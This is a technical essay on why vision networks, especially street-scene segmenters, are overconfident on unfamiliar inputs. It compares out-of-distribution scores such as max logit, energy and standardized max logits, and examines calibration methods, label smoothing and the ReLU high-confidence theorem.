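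Training a prior network sets explicit targets for the precision and needs unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Malinin and Gales (2019) improved the method in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*. With their settings and 19 classes, the targets for a clear car would be 101 for car and 1 for every other class, which sum to a precision of 119. For an unfamiliar input, the target would be 1 for every class, giving a precision of 19.

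Their original loss handled ambiguous inputs badly. For a shape equally likely to be a car or a truck, the target was a distribution with one peak at "certainly car" and another at "certainly truck". The network could cover both peaks only by spreading out its own distribution, which lowered the precision as if the shape were unfamiliar. The 2019 loss averages the targets instead, giving 51 for car, 51 for truck and 1 for each other class, so the precision stays at 119. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.7% with the original loss alone, 7.5% with the new one and 8.0% with standard training.

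*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a Fishyscapes comparison that includes a segmentation network of this type, Dirichlet DeepLab. Dirichlet DeepLab had the best average precision on Lost & Found, the 34.3% listed earlier. But its false positive rate at 95% recall was 47.4%, slightly worse than with softmax confidence, and its mean IoU on the known classes was 70.5%, about ten points below the standard network's. It isn't clear that the Dirichlet precision caused the gain in average precision, because training with a target of 1 for every class also pushes the softmax probabilities toward uniform, which should lower ordinary confidence on unfamiliar pixels.

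### Not the "softmax bottleneck"

The "softmax bottleneck" that Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) describe in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* is a limit on the rank of a language model's logits, which is a different problem from the lost level. In each context, the model computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary by applying the same linear map to a feature vector of $d$ numbers. A table of these logits, with one row per context and one column per word, therefore has rank at most $d$, meaning that its rows combine at most $d$ independent patterns. Yang and colleagues put $d$ in the hundreds and vocabularies at around 100,000 words. If the true probabilities need a much higher rank, no amount of training can reproduce them.

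As *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the theorem, the limit applies only when the number of features, $d$, is less than the rank of the true log-probabilities minus one. The one is subtracted because adding the same constant to all of a pixel's scores doesn't change its probabilities. With 19 classes, the rank is at most 19, so 18 features are enough, and segmentation networks have hundreds. The rank limit therefore can't explain confident errors in street scenes.

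### Two pixels in the wrong order

Suppose a distant vehicle could be a car or a truck. Its logits are 8 for each of those classes and 0 for the other 17. Elsewhere in the image, an unknown object has a logit of 7 for road and 0 for the other 18 classes.

| Score | Car or truck | Unknown object | Pixel that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.50 | 0.98 | Unknown object |
| Softmax entropy (nats) | 0.72 | 0.13 | Unknown object |
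| Max logit | 8 | 7 | Vehicle |
| Log-sum-exp | 8.70 | 7.02 | Vehicle |

Max logit is simply the largest logit. Log-sum-exp is $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is also the logarithm of the Dirichlet precision: 5,979 for the vehicle and 1,115 for the object. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, call its negative the energy and connect it to the other scores:

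$$\ln \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that softmax confidence is a poor detector because subtracting one term from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

However, a score that is better at finding unknown objects, such as max logit, can be worse at finding mix-ups between known classes. An ordinary road pixel could have the same logits as the unknown object, and its label would almost always be right, while the vehicle's label is wrong about half the time. Softmax confidence correctly ranks the road pixel above the vehicle, but max logit ranks it below.

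### How much the logits help

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) made max logit a standard baseline. When an object is pasted into a test image, mismatched lighting can give it away, so for their StreetHazards dataset the researchers placed 3D models inside a driving simulator and rendered the whole scene with consistent light and weather. The dataset has 12 known classes, including a "background" class for everything else, and 250 unknown objects, such as kangaroos, pirate ships and bathtubs. Its 5,125 training images come from three simulated towns and its 1,500 test images from two others. A companion dataset, BDD-Anomaly, consists of real photographs, with motorcycles, trains and bicycles withheld from training to serve as unknown objects.

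Max logit beat softmax confidence on both datasets. It also beat an autoencoder (a network that tries to reconstruct the image) and the spread of predictions over repeated runs with random units switched off. The probability of the background class was a poor detector on StreetHazards, with an AUROC of 58.6%, so having a class for "everything else" wasn't enough to detect unfamiliar pixels reliably. All of these results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in a car, because Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure within single images and averaged the results, whereas a car needs one threshold for all images.

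Liu and colleagues tested energy on whole images, using a CIFAR-10 classifier. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence also accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over six datasets, while energy accepted 33.0%. AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was only slightly higher for energy than for softmax confidence (91.9% versus 90.9%), and it was lower on two of the six datasets.

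Only the order of the scores matters for rejection, so energy helps only where it ranks inputs differently from softmax confidence, as in the car-and-truck example. Liu and colleagues illustrate energy's advantage with a familiar image and an unfamiliar one whose softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99 and whose negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. The gap in energy is much wider, but a softmax threshold of 0.995 would separate the two images just as well.

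### Different ranges for different classes

Jung and colleagues found that max logits have a different typical range for each predicted class. Suppose they average 12 on road pixels and 7 on train pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A dog that the network labels as road with a max logit of 8 then looks safer than an average train pixel. To correct this, Jung and colleagues compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the max logit for each predicted class on the training images, and standardize:

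$$S = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. In the example, the dog's score becomes −2 and the train pixel's becomes 0.

Standardizing the scores required no retraining. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, it raised average precision from 18.8% to 27.6% and cut the false positive rate at 95% recall from 38.1% to 15.5%. Jung and colleagues then added two filters. One replaces the scores along class borders with those of nearby pixels, and the other smooths the scores over a wider area.

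The table gives average precision, then the false positive rate at 95% recall, both in percent. The first two rows come from Hendrycks and colleagues and the others from Jung and colleagues.

| Test set | Softmax confidence | Max logit | Standardized max logit with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | 6.6 / 33.7 | 10.6 / 26.5 | – |
| BDD-Anomaly | 3.7 / 24.5 | 5.4 / 14.0 | – |
| Lost & Found, validation | 6.0 / 45.6 | 18.8 / 38.1 | 36.6 / 14.5 |
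| Static, validation | 14.2 / 34.1 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 48.7 / 16.8 |
| Road Anomaly | 20.6 / 68.4 | 24.4 / 64.9 | 25.8 / 49.7 |

Jung and colleagues also measured how rejecting pixels affects segmentation of the known classes. They set each score's threshold to catch 95% of the Lost & Found obstacle pixels, then applied it to ordinary Cityscapes images, where the network's mean IoU is 80.3% without rejection. Mean IoU fell to 19.2% with softmax confidence, 26.2% with max logit, and 68.7% with the standardized and filtered score.

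This success did not carry over to every benchmark. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports that on the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images, standardized max logits have an average precision of 21.7% on anomalies and 18.6% on obstacles, compared with 40.4% and 43.4% for plain softmax confidence. The two scores may not come from the same network, so the comparison is rough. Still, such a failure is plausible because the class averages come from Cityscapes. If snow or darkness lowers the max logit of ordinary road, the road will look abnormal compared with the Cityscapes averages.

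### Training gives the level no meaning

For the lost level to explain the failure of softmax confidence, it has to contain information about familiarity. Nothing in cross-entropy training puts such information there. At a pixel with correct class $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to one, so the 19 gradients add up to zero. In the earlier road example, if road is correct, the gradient pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.053 and pushes the other 18 down with a combined strength of 0.053. There is never a push that raises or lowers all 19 together.

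Training changes the logits only by changing the network's weights. The final layer computes $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the pixel's feature vector and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias of class $k$. The mean logit therefore depends on the features and on the averages of the weights and biases over the 19 classes. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) showed that the gradient never changes these averages. They keep their random starting values unless training uses weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step. With weight decay, they shrink exponentially towards zero at a rate that doesn't depend on the data. Measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier, matched the predicted curves almost perfectly.

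The averages don't necessarily vanish by the end of training. In a hypothetical run of 40,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, they would keep 82% of their starting value, or 14% with the usual momentum of 0.9. Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient separately can also move the averages, but the loss still doesn't depend on their values.

So the common level of the logits is mostly left over from the random initialization. It can vary from pixel to pixel because the features do, but any link with how familiar a pixel is would be accidental. If weight decay has removed the common level completely, the softmax discards no information, and we can calculate the max logit exactly from the 19 probabilities.

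This also weakens the theoretical case for energy. Liu and colleagues relate energy to the probability density of the inputs, so that a high energy would mean an improbable image. But adding any function of the image equally to all the logits would change the energies without affecting the training loss. Training does tend to lower the energy of familiar inputs, as they say, but it can do so by spreading the logits apart without moving their mean, and the probabilities also show that spread. For example, nineteen logits of zero have a log-sum-exp of 2.94. If one logit is 9 and the others are −0.5, the mean is still zero but the log-sum-exp is 9.00.

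### Where max logit's gains come from

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the average logit alone as a score, on networks that recognize several kinds of object in one image. Its AUROC was 47.9% with one training dataset and 55.5% with another, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while max logit had 90.9% and 90.3%. The average logit was almost useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs even though training does determine it in these networks, which give each class its own yes-or-no output instead of using a softmax.

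*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar mean logits, but familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower logits for the other classes. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the largest logit and each of the others. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change LogitGap, so the score uses only information that the softmax preserves.

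LogitGap correctly ranks the vehicle (7.56) above the unknown object (7.00). Softmax confidence does too if all the logits are first divided by a temperature of 10, which gives 0.104 for the vehicle and 0.101 for the object. Neither score uses the common level of the logits, so losing that level cannot be the cause of the wrong ranking in this example. Ordinary softmax confidence fails here because it depends almost entirely on the strongest rival. If one rival has the same logit as the top class, confidence cannot exceed 0.5, however far behind the other 17 classes are. If the common level is roughly constant, max logit instead measures how far the top class stands above the average of all the classes.

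Results on street scenes fit this account in part. Entropy is another score that a common shift cannot affect. In the tests of Jung and colleagues, it had an average precision of 13.9% on Lost & Found, compared with 6.0% for softmax confidence and 18.8% for max logit. More than half of max logit's advantage was thus available from the probabilities. The same is true on Static. But entropy had almost the same false positive rate at 95% recall as softmax confidence, so it doesn't account for max logit's improvement there. (That improvement is not reliable either: with a smaller ResNet-50 encoder, max logit's false positive rate was 49.0%, against 45.0% for softmax confidence.)

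If softmax confidence falls short because other classes also score highly, max logit should help most where this often happens with familiar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument for datasets with hundreds of similar classes, such as breeds of dog. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, max logit raised the AUROC by only 0.14 points. For a classifier of 365 types of place, the gain was almost ten points, but much of it came from artificial test images such as noise and blobs. On photographs of unseen types of place, the gain was three points.

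StreetHazards has only 12 classes, and few of them are similar. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its classes compete at the borders between regions. Softmax confidence must drop where road meets sidewalk, but the max logit can stay high if one class takes over from the other, which they call a "hand-off". This probably happens only in part, because many networks interpolate logits between coarse grid cells. Halfway between a cell with logits of 8 for road and 0 for sidewalk and a cell with the reverse, both logits are 4, so the max logit drops too. When Jung and colleagues applied their border and smoothing filters to softmax confidence, its average precision on Lost & Found rose by only 1.1 points, and its false positive rate got worse. Max logit is nearly 13 points ahead of softmax confidence on the same images, so borders are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

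Max logit also depends on the length of the feature vector, since a longer vector scales up all the products $w_k \cdot h$. This helps if familiar inputs have longer vectors, but *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that unfamiliar inputs can have long ones too, which raises their scores. Its method uses only the angle between the input's features and the average features of each class.

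Keeping the common level of the logits, as max logit does and softmax does not, can make detection worse. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Liang and colleagues found that softmax confidence generally separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than max logit does. To test directly whether the common level helps in segmentation networks, one could subtract the mean logit at every pixel before taking the maximum. If average precision on Lost & Found stayed near 19%, the common level would have contributed little or nothing.

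## Do cross-entropy training and overfitting make the network overconfident?

Two of the four proposed causes, the cross-entropy loss and overfitting, concern training. Training could leave a network confident about a sheep in the road in two ways. It could inflate all the logits, which would make confidence too high on both familiar and unfamiliar pixels. Or it could get confidence about right on familiar pixels and leave it undetermined everywhere else. Only the second would do much damage to rejection, because inflating all the logits mostly preserves the ranking of pixels by confidence.

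### Larger logits keep lowering the loss

Suppose a network labels a training pixel correctly, and its top logit is 5 above each of the other 18. Call this gap the margin. The softmax confidence is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 18} \approx 0.89$$

and the loss is 0.114. Now double the weights and biases of the final layer, which doubles every logit. The margin becomes 10, the confidence 0.9992 and the loss 0.0008. No pixel in any image changes class, so accuracy stays the same. But an unfamiliar pixel that the network labels as road with a margin of 3 goes from a confidence of 0.53 to 0.96, although nothing in training concerned that pixel.

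The loss falls with any such increase as long as the labels are right. If we multiply all the logits at a pixel by $\beta$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

where $p_k$ are the probabilities at that scale. The sum is an average of the logits, so it can't exceed the largest one. If the correct class $y$ has the largest logit, the slope is negative at every scale. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove the corresponding result for a whole dataset. With no errors, the loss falls forever as the scale grows. With at least one error, there is exactly one best scale. For example, if every pixel has a margin of 5 over equal rivals and 1% of the labels are wrong, the best scale is 1.5, which brings the confidence to 0.99.

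*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in the error-free case, gradient descent on a linear classifier without regularisation moves the direction of the weights very slowly towards the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Meanwhile, the length of the weight vector grows without limit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states. Because the direction converges so slowly, engineers have a reason to keep training after the last error has gone: the classifier can still improve even while its loss on held-out data gets worse.

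Segmentation networks don't quite meet these conditions. They still misclassify some training pixels, partly because annotators draw borders imprecisely, and weight decay limits the size of the weights. But a deep network can enlarge the logits selectively on pixels it already classifies correctly, so a few errors at borders need not stop the logits from growing on open road.

### Overfitting the probabilities

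Guo and colleagues made the connection between modern training and overconfidence well known. They varied the depth and width of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ECE grew substantially with both. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Increasing weight decay continued to improve the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the point where accuracy was best.

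In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the test images got worse. This can happen because cross-entropy depends on how wrong each prediction is, while test error only counts the wrong ones. Suppose that 29 of 100 test images are misclassified, with a probability of 0.05 for the correct class, and the other 71 are classified correctly with a probability of 0.82. The average loss is about 1.0. If two more images become right and the probability for all the correctly classified images rises to 0.95, but the probability of the correct class drops to 0.005 on the remaining 27, the average loss rises to about 1.5. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that in real networks the test loss rose on misclassified images, where the predictions became increasingly peaked on the wrong class, but not on correctly classified ones.

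Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", since a deeper or less regularised network differs in more than the size of its logits. Joo and Chung (2020) tested the effect of logit size more directly in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*. They added a penalty on the squared size of the logits when training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The typical size of the logits fell from 43.8 to 10.6 and ECE fell from 13.95% to 5.52%, while accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8%. In a second architecture, ECE fell less, from 16.9% to 10.8%. So large logits cause a good part of the overconfidence on familiar kinds of image, but not all of it.

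Ordinary weight decay was a poor substitute, because the logits were still much too large at ten times the usual rate and the weights collapsed to zero at thirty times. Joo and Chung also found that the network's average confidence was nearly the same on training images as on new images from the same source, but its probabilities fitted the new images much less well. This is the simplest form of overfitting, in which the network stays confident on new images even though it is less accurate on them.

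### Later classifiers broke the trend

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that calibration did not generally worsen as networks became larger and more accurate. This suggests that capacity and cross-entropy training are not enough to cause overconfidence. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses ordinary convolutions, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues studied.

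Within most families, the larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted. On artificially distorted images, however, the larger networks were better calibrated in most families. The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the differences between families. For one ResNet, the ECE after a standard correction was 1.85% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Longer pretraining did make networks more accurate and less well calibrated, which fits the explanation based on growing logits. Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture matters most.

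All such comparisons need some caution. In one family of ResNets, the correlation between ECE and classification error changed sign with the number of bins used to compute ECE. Calibration may also matter less for rejection than it seems. Of two ResNets, the more accurate but less well calibrated one had the lower total cost of errors and rejections at rejection rates up to 70%.

The better calibration of newer classifiers did not carry over to street scenes in bad weather, where transformer-based segmenters were about as badly calibrated as ResNets. On ordinary Cityscapes images, however, neither kind had much calibration error. The contrast was even clearer for the network trained on the computer game GTA, which was almost perfectly calibrated on held-out game images but badly calibrated on real streets. Overfitting should have caused miscalibration on the held-out game images too, unless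 they were nearly copies of the training images.

Large logits are appropriate on familiar pixels. A network that is right about a clear stretch of road 999 times in 1,000 should have a confidence of 0.999 there. If the other 18 classes have equal logits, the road logit must exceed them by 9.8 to reach that confidence. We still need to explain why this margin doesn't shrink on unfamiliar pixels.

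### Pixels that never enter the loss

Cross-entropy determines the right probabilities only for the kinds of input that occur in the labelled data. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) explicitly restricts its analysis of training losses to inputs that the data source can produce, since any others have probability zero and contribute nothing to the expected loss.

Two networks could agree on every pixel of streets like those in Cityscapes but differ on a sheep, with one giving each class a probability of 1/19 and the other giving road 0.99. They would have the same training loss, validation loss and ECE, and more images of the same streets would not favour either. A network's output for the sheep depends on how its layers extend the patterns learned from labelled pixels, and the loss does not penalise a confident extension.

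The same gap exists inside the training images, because training skips the void regions, which could otherwise serve as examples of the unfamiliar. The gradient on every logit there is zero whatever the network predicts, so the loss doesn't penalize a confident "car" on an unidentifiable object. Void pixels can still affect training, because the filters that classify nearby labelled pixels also cover them, but this doesn't train the network to be uncertain on the void region itself. One could instead set a target of 1/19 for every class there, which would be a small-scale version of training with outlier images.

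Every label also puts all its probability on one of the 19 classes, so the network learns to estimate the probability of each class given that the pixel belongs to one of them. "Person" may even be a reasonable choice among the 19 for the tiger that DeepLabV3+ labelled that way. A high probability would then mean only that the other 18 classes fit worse.

### Why one temperature does not fix the problem

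Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, the temperature $T$, helps to separate inflated logits from missing constraints. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. Engineers usually choose the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled images, and they leave the network unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising $T$ raises the entropy unless all the logits are equal, and that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted class. They also warn that if the held-out set is so small that the network makes no errors on it, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction certain.

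A single temperature works well on familiar data. It reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which adjusts the logits with a full matrix of weights, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the held-out images. The success of a single temperature suggests that most of the calibration error on familiar images comes from logits that are too large by a common factor.

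Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, obtained a similar result on Cityscapes. Fitting the temperature on 50 images reduced the ECE of an ensemble of five segmentation networks from 5.8% to 1.2%. They had trained the networks on a mixture of cross-entropy and a loss that measures overlap with the annotation, so the original error isn't due to cross-entropy alone. Matrix scaling changed 3.8% of the labels, and half of those changes turned a correct label into a wrong one.

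Kirscher and colleagues built a version of matrix scaling that cannot use the common level of the logits, which the softmax discards. On Cityscapes, this version had a lower ECE than full matrix scaling, 3.4% against 4.5%, so access to the common level did not help here either.

If inflation were the whole problem, the same temperature would correct unfamiliar images too. Suppose that a network has a confidence of 0.99 on familiar pixels and is right 95% of the time. On pixels from a new city, its confidence is 0.90 and it is right 60% of the time. With 18 equal rivals, the correct temperature for the familiar pixels is 1.28:

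| | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | Confidence at $T = 1.28$ | Confidence at $T = 1.54$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pixels | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| New city | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A temperature of 1.54 would be right for the new city, but it makes the network underconfident at home.

Real results can be worse than this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on satellite images with artificial cloud. It helped on clear images, but under moderately severe cloud the average ECE rose from 40.0% to 40.3% for networks pretrained on satellite data and from 24.1% to 25.1% for general-purpose ones. On street scenes, by contrast, temperature scaling had helped a little under shift. *DA-Cal* (2026), which adapts segmenters from computer-game images to real ones, argues that a single temperature ignores a pixel's position in the image, and predicts a map of temperatures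 instead.

Temperature scaling also has little effect on which pixels a car would reject. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35 narrowed the calibration gap by two to four points at mid-range confidence but hardly changed it near 0 and 1, where 90% of the pixels lay. The ranking of pixels by certainty stayed the same, and passing the least certain ones to another decision-maker worked no better than without scaling.

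The doubled logits from the start of this section illustrate why. The unfamiliar pixel rose to 0.96, but the training pixel rose to 0.9992, so a threshold of 0.98 would still separate them. A threshold chosen before the doubling, such as 0.7, would accept both. Inflation can therefore ruin a fixed threshold, but one can repair it by choosing a new one. (There is a numerical exception. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 20, and pixels beyond that point tie.)

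### Label smoothing improves calibration and harms rejection

Label smoothing keeps the loss from falling indefinitely as the logit margin grows. It replaces the hard target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with a mixture of that target and a uniform distribution. With a smoothing level $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 19 classes, the target is 0.905 for the correct class and 0.005 for each other class. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by 5.15, and a larger margin increases the loss.

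Growing logits do not seem to be the main obstacle to rejection, since label smoothing restrains them but does not help. Smoothing tends to improve calibration, as Müller and colleagues reported in 2019, but Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that it makes rejection worse. They trained DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes and two image classifiers on ImageNet, varying only the smoothing level. More smoothing led to more errors among the most confident predictions, even where it improved overall accuracy. In one street scene, networks with and without smoothing both labelled part of a sidewalk as road, but only the smoothed network was highly confident. On ImageNet, limiting errors to 1% of accepted images would have required rejecting nearly all of the smoothed networks' predictions.

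Label smoothing did more harm on unfamiliar-looking images. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of the mixture. With standard training, a ResNet-50 had 1,148 sketches among the accepted images and got 6.4% of them wrong. With a smoothing level of 0.1, it had 1,666 and got 17.8% wrong. At 0.3, the error rate on accepted sketches reached 27.4%. The error rate on accepted photographs rose only from 1.2% with standard training to 3.8% at 0.3.

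Their explanation starts from the gradient. Compared with plain cross-entropy, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

$$\alpha\left(\pi - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the true probability of the predicted class and $K$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 19 classes, the push is 0.095 when the prediction is certainly right. When it is certainly wrong, the push is −0.005, which slightly raises the logit. Smoothing thus lowers confidence most where confidence is deserved. On new images, the smoothed networks did have higher top logits on errors than on correct predictions with the same softmax confidence, as this account predicts. With standard training there was little difference. Dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size undid most of the harm to smoothed networks and did almost nothing for the others.

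The sketches are a condition shift because their classes are on the list. Xia and colleagues left the effect of smoothing on detecting unknown classes to future work.

### Other losses separate calibration from detection

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy at each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\gamma$ is a constant. This gives little weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. With $\gamma = 1$, the gradient towards higher confidence at $p = 0.99$ is a fiftieth as strong as under cross-entropy. It never reaches zero, so focal loss slows the growth of the logits without limiting their size. Consistent with this, *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* measured the final layer's weights during training and found that they ended up larger under cross-entropy than under focal loss.

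Zhan and colleagues compared several losses, including focal loss, on small training sets. They also tested whether the softmax confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, and from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. The ECE values are for training sets of 5,000 images.

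| Training loss | ECE on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| Focal loss | 4.5 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 9.2 | 86.0 | 91.3 |
| Brier loss (squared error) | 7.7 | 86.6 | 93.3 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 6.8 | 87.0 | 94.3 |

Calibration on familiar images was evidently a poor predictor of how confidence would behave on unfamiliar ones. Focal loss had the best calibration but was no better than cross-entropy at detecting unfamiliar images. Brier loss was calibrated about as badly as cross-entropy but was five points better at detecting the house-number images. Even mean absolute error, which had the worst calibration in the table, beat focal loss on those images by four points.

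Generative cross-entropy, the method that Zhan and colleagues propose, did best at detection. It divides each example's probability for its correct class by the sum of the probabilities that all the examples in the training batch give to that class:

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} p(y_i \mid x_j)}$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch. Their explanation is that a uniform rise in confidence cancels out, so the loss no longer rewards it. That is true if the probability of a class rises by the same factor on every example, but larger logits raise it on the class's own examples and lower it on the others. Suppose a batch has equally many examples of each class, and the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by the same amount on every example. The sum in the denominator then doesn't change with the size of the logits, and the loss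 falls with larger logits exactly as cross-entropy does, so the improvement must come at least partly from something else.

Under cross-entropy, the AUROC on house numbers had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs that differed only in their random seed, compared with 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The network labelled house numbers with high confidence in some runs and much lower confidence in others. Such differences are to be expected if the loss does not determine confidence on very unfamiliar inputs. The loss still has some indirect influence there, because with Brier loss the standard deviation on house numbers was only 0.5.

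## Do ReLU activations force high confidence on unfamiliar inputs?

The training loss does not determine how a network responds to an unfamiliar object, such as a sheep in the road. The third proposed cause of high confidence on such objects rests on a theorem about ReLU networks, which states that softmax confidence approaches one as we scale up almost any input indefinitely. The theorem is correct, but it applies to inputs scaled up very far, and an unknown object on a road does not produce such an input.

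### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

For any given image, each ReLU in the network is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Suppose we keep that pattern of switches fixed. Each unit then multiplies its input by one or by zero, which is a linear operation. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and the interpolation that stretches the logits to full size are also linear, apart from added constants. Chaining all these steps gives a single affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

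$$z = Vx + a$$

Here $x$ is the image as a single list of pixel values, and $z$ contains the logits at one output pixel. Row $v_k$ of the matrix $V$ determines how the logit of class $k$ changes with each pixel value.

A different pattern of switches gives a different $V$ and $a$. The images that share a pattern form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. The number of polytopes is finite because the switches have a finite number of settings. The logits change continuously from one polytope to the next. Such a function is called piecewise affine. The number of pieces can be enormous, since a layer with 512 ReLU outputs in each cell of a 128 by 256 grid has almost 17 million switches.

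### The theorem and its proof

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow. They assume that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

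"Almost every" means the exceptions have zero volume. The condition on the rows is mild, since two identical rows would mean the logits of two classes differ by a constant throughout a region.

The proof has three steps.

1. The ray ends in one region. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves along a straight ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, and there are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one of them.
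2. The logits then grow linearly. In the last region, $z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, which is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $v_k \cdot x$.
3. The largest slope wins. If class $k$ has the largest slope, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,+\, a_j - a_k}}$$

and every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero. Two classes can tie for the largest slope only if $x$ lies exactly on a flat surface of zero volume.

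Only differences between slopes matter, so even if all 19 logits fall as $\alpha$ grows, the one that falls most slowly ends up with all the probability.

For example, a two-class network might have a single input $x$, a logit difference of $2x$, and training data between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$, the edge of the data, its confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88. At $x = 10$, its confidence is within about two billionths of 1. The unfamiliar input therefore gets a higher confidence than any training example, so any softmax confidence threshold that rejects it also rejects all of them.

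Temperature scaling can't change this order. With a temperature of 5, confidence drops to 0.98 at $x = 10$ and to 0.60 at $x = 1$, and at $x = 50$ the network is as confident as it was at $x = 10$ without scaling. Hein and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of the outputs can solve the problem and that a guarantee requires a different architecture.

### A network that becomes uncertain far away

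An older architecture, the radial basis function network, does the opposite. It computes each logit from the distances between the input and stored training examples $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every example, all the exponentials approach zero, so the logits do too, and the softmax returns nearly equal probabilities. In the one-dimensional case, we could store one example at 1 with weight 2 and another at −1 with weight −2, set $\gamma = 1$, and use the sum as the logit difference. The confidence at $x = 1$ is again 0.88, but it falls to 0.51 at $x = 3$, and at $x = 10$ it equals 0.5 to more than 30 decimal places.

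Hein and colleagues also calculate the distance at which the probabilities become nearly uniform. With 19 classes, $\gamma = 1$ and class weights that differ by at most 100 in total, every probability is within 0.01 of 1/19 once the nearest stored example is more than about 2.5 units away. The contrast shows that the softmax does not itself cause high confidence far from the data. It can give certainty or complete uncertainty there, depending on what the earlier layers compute.

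### Training on noise

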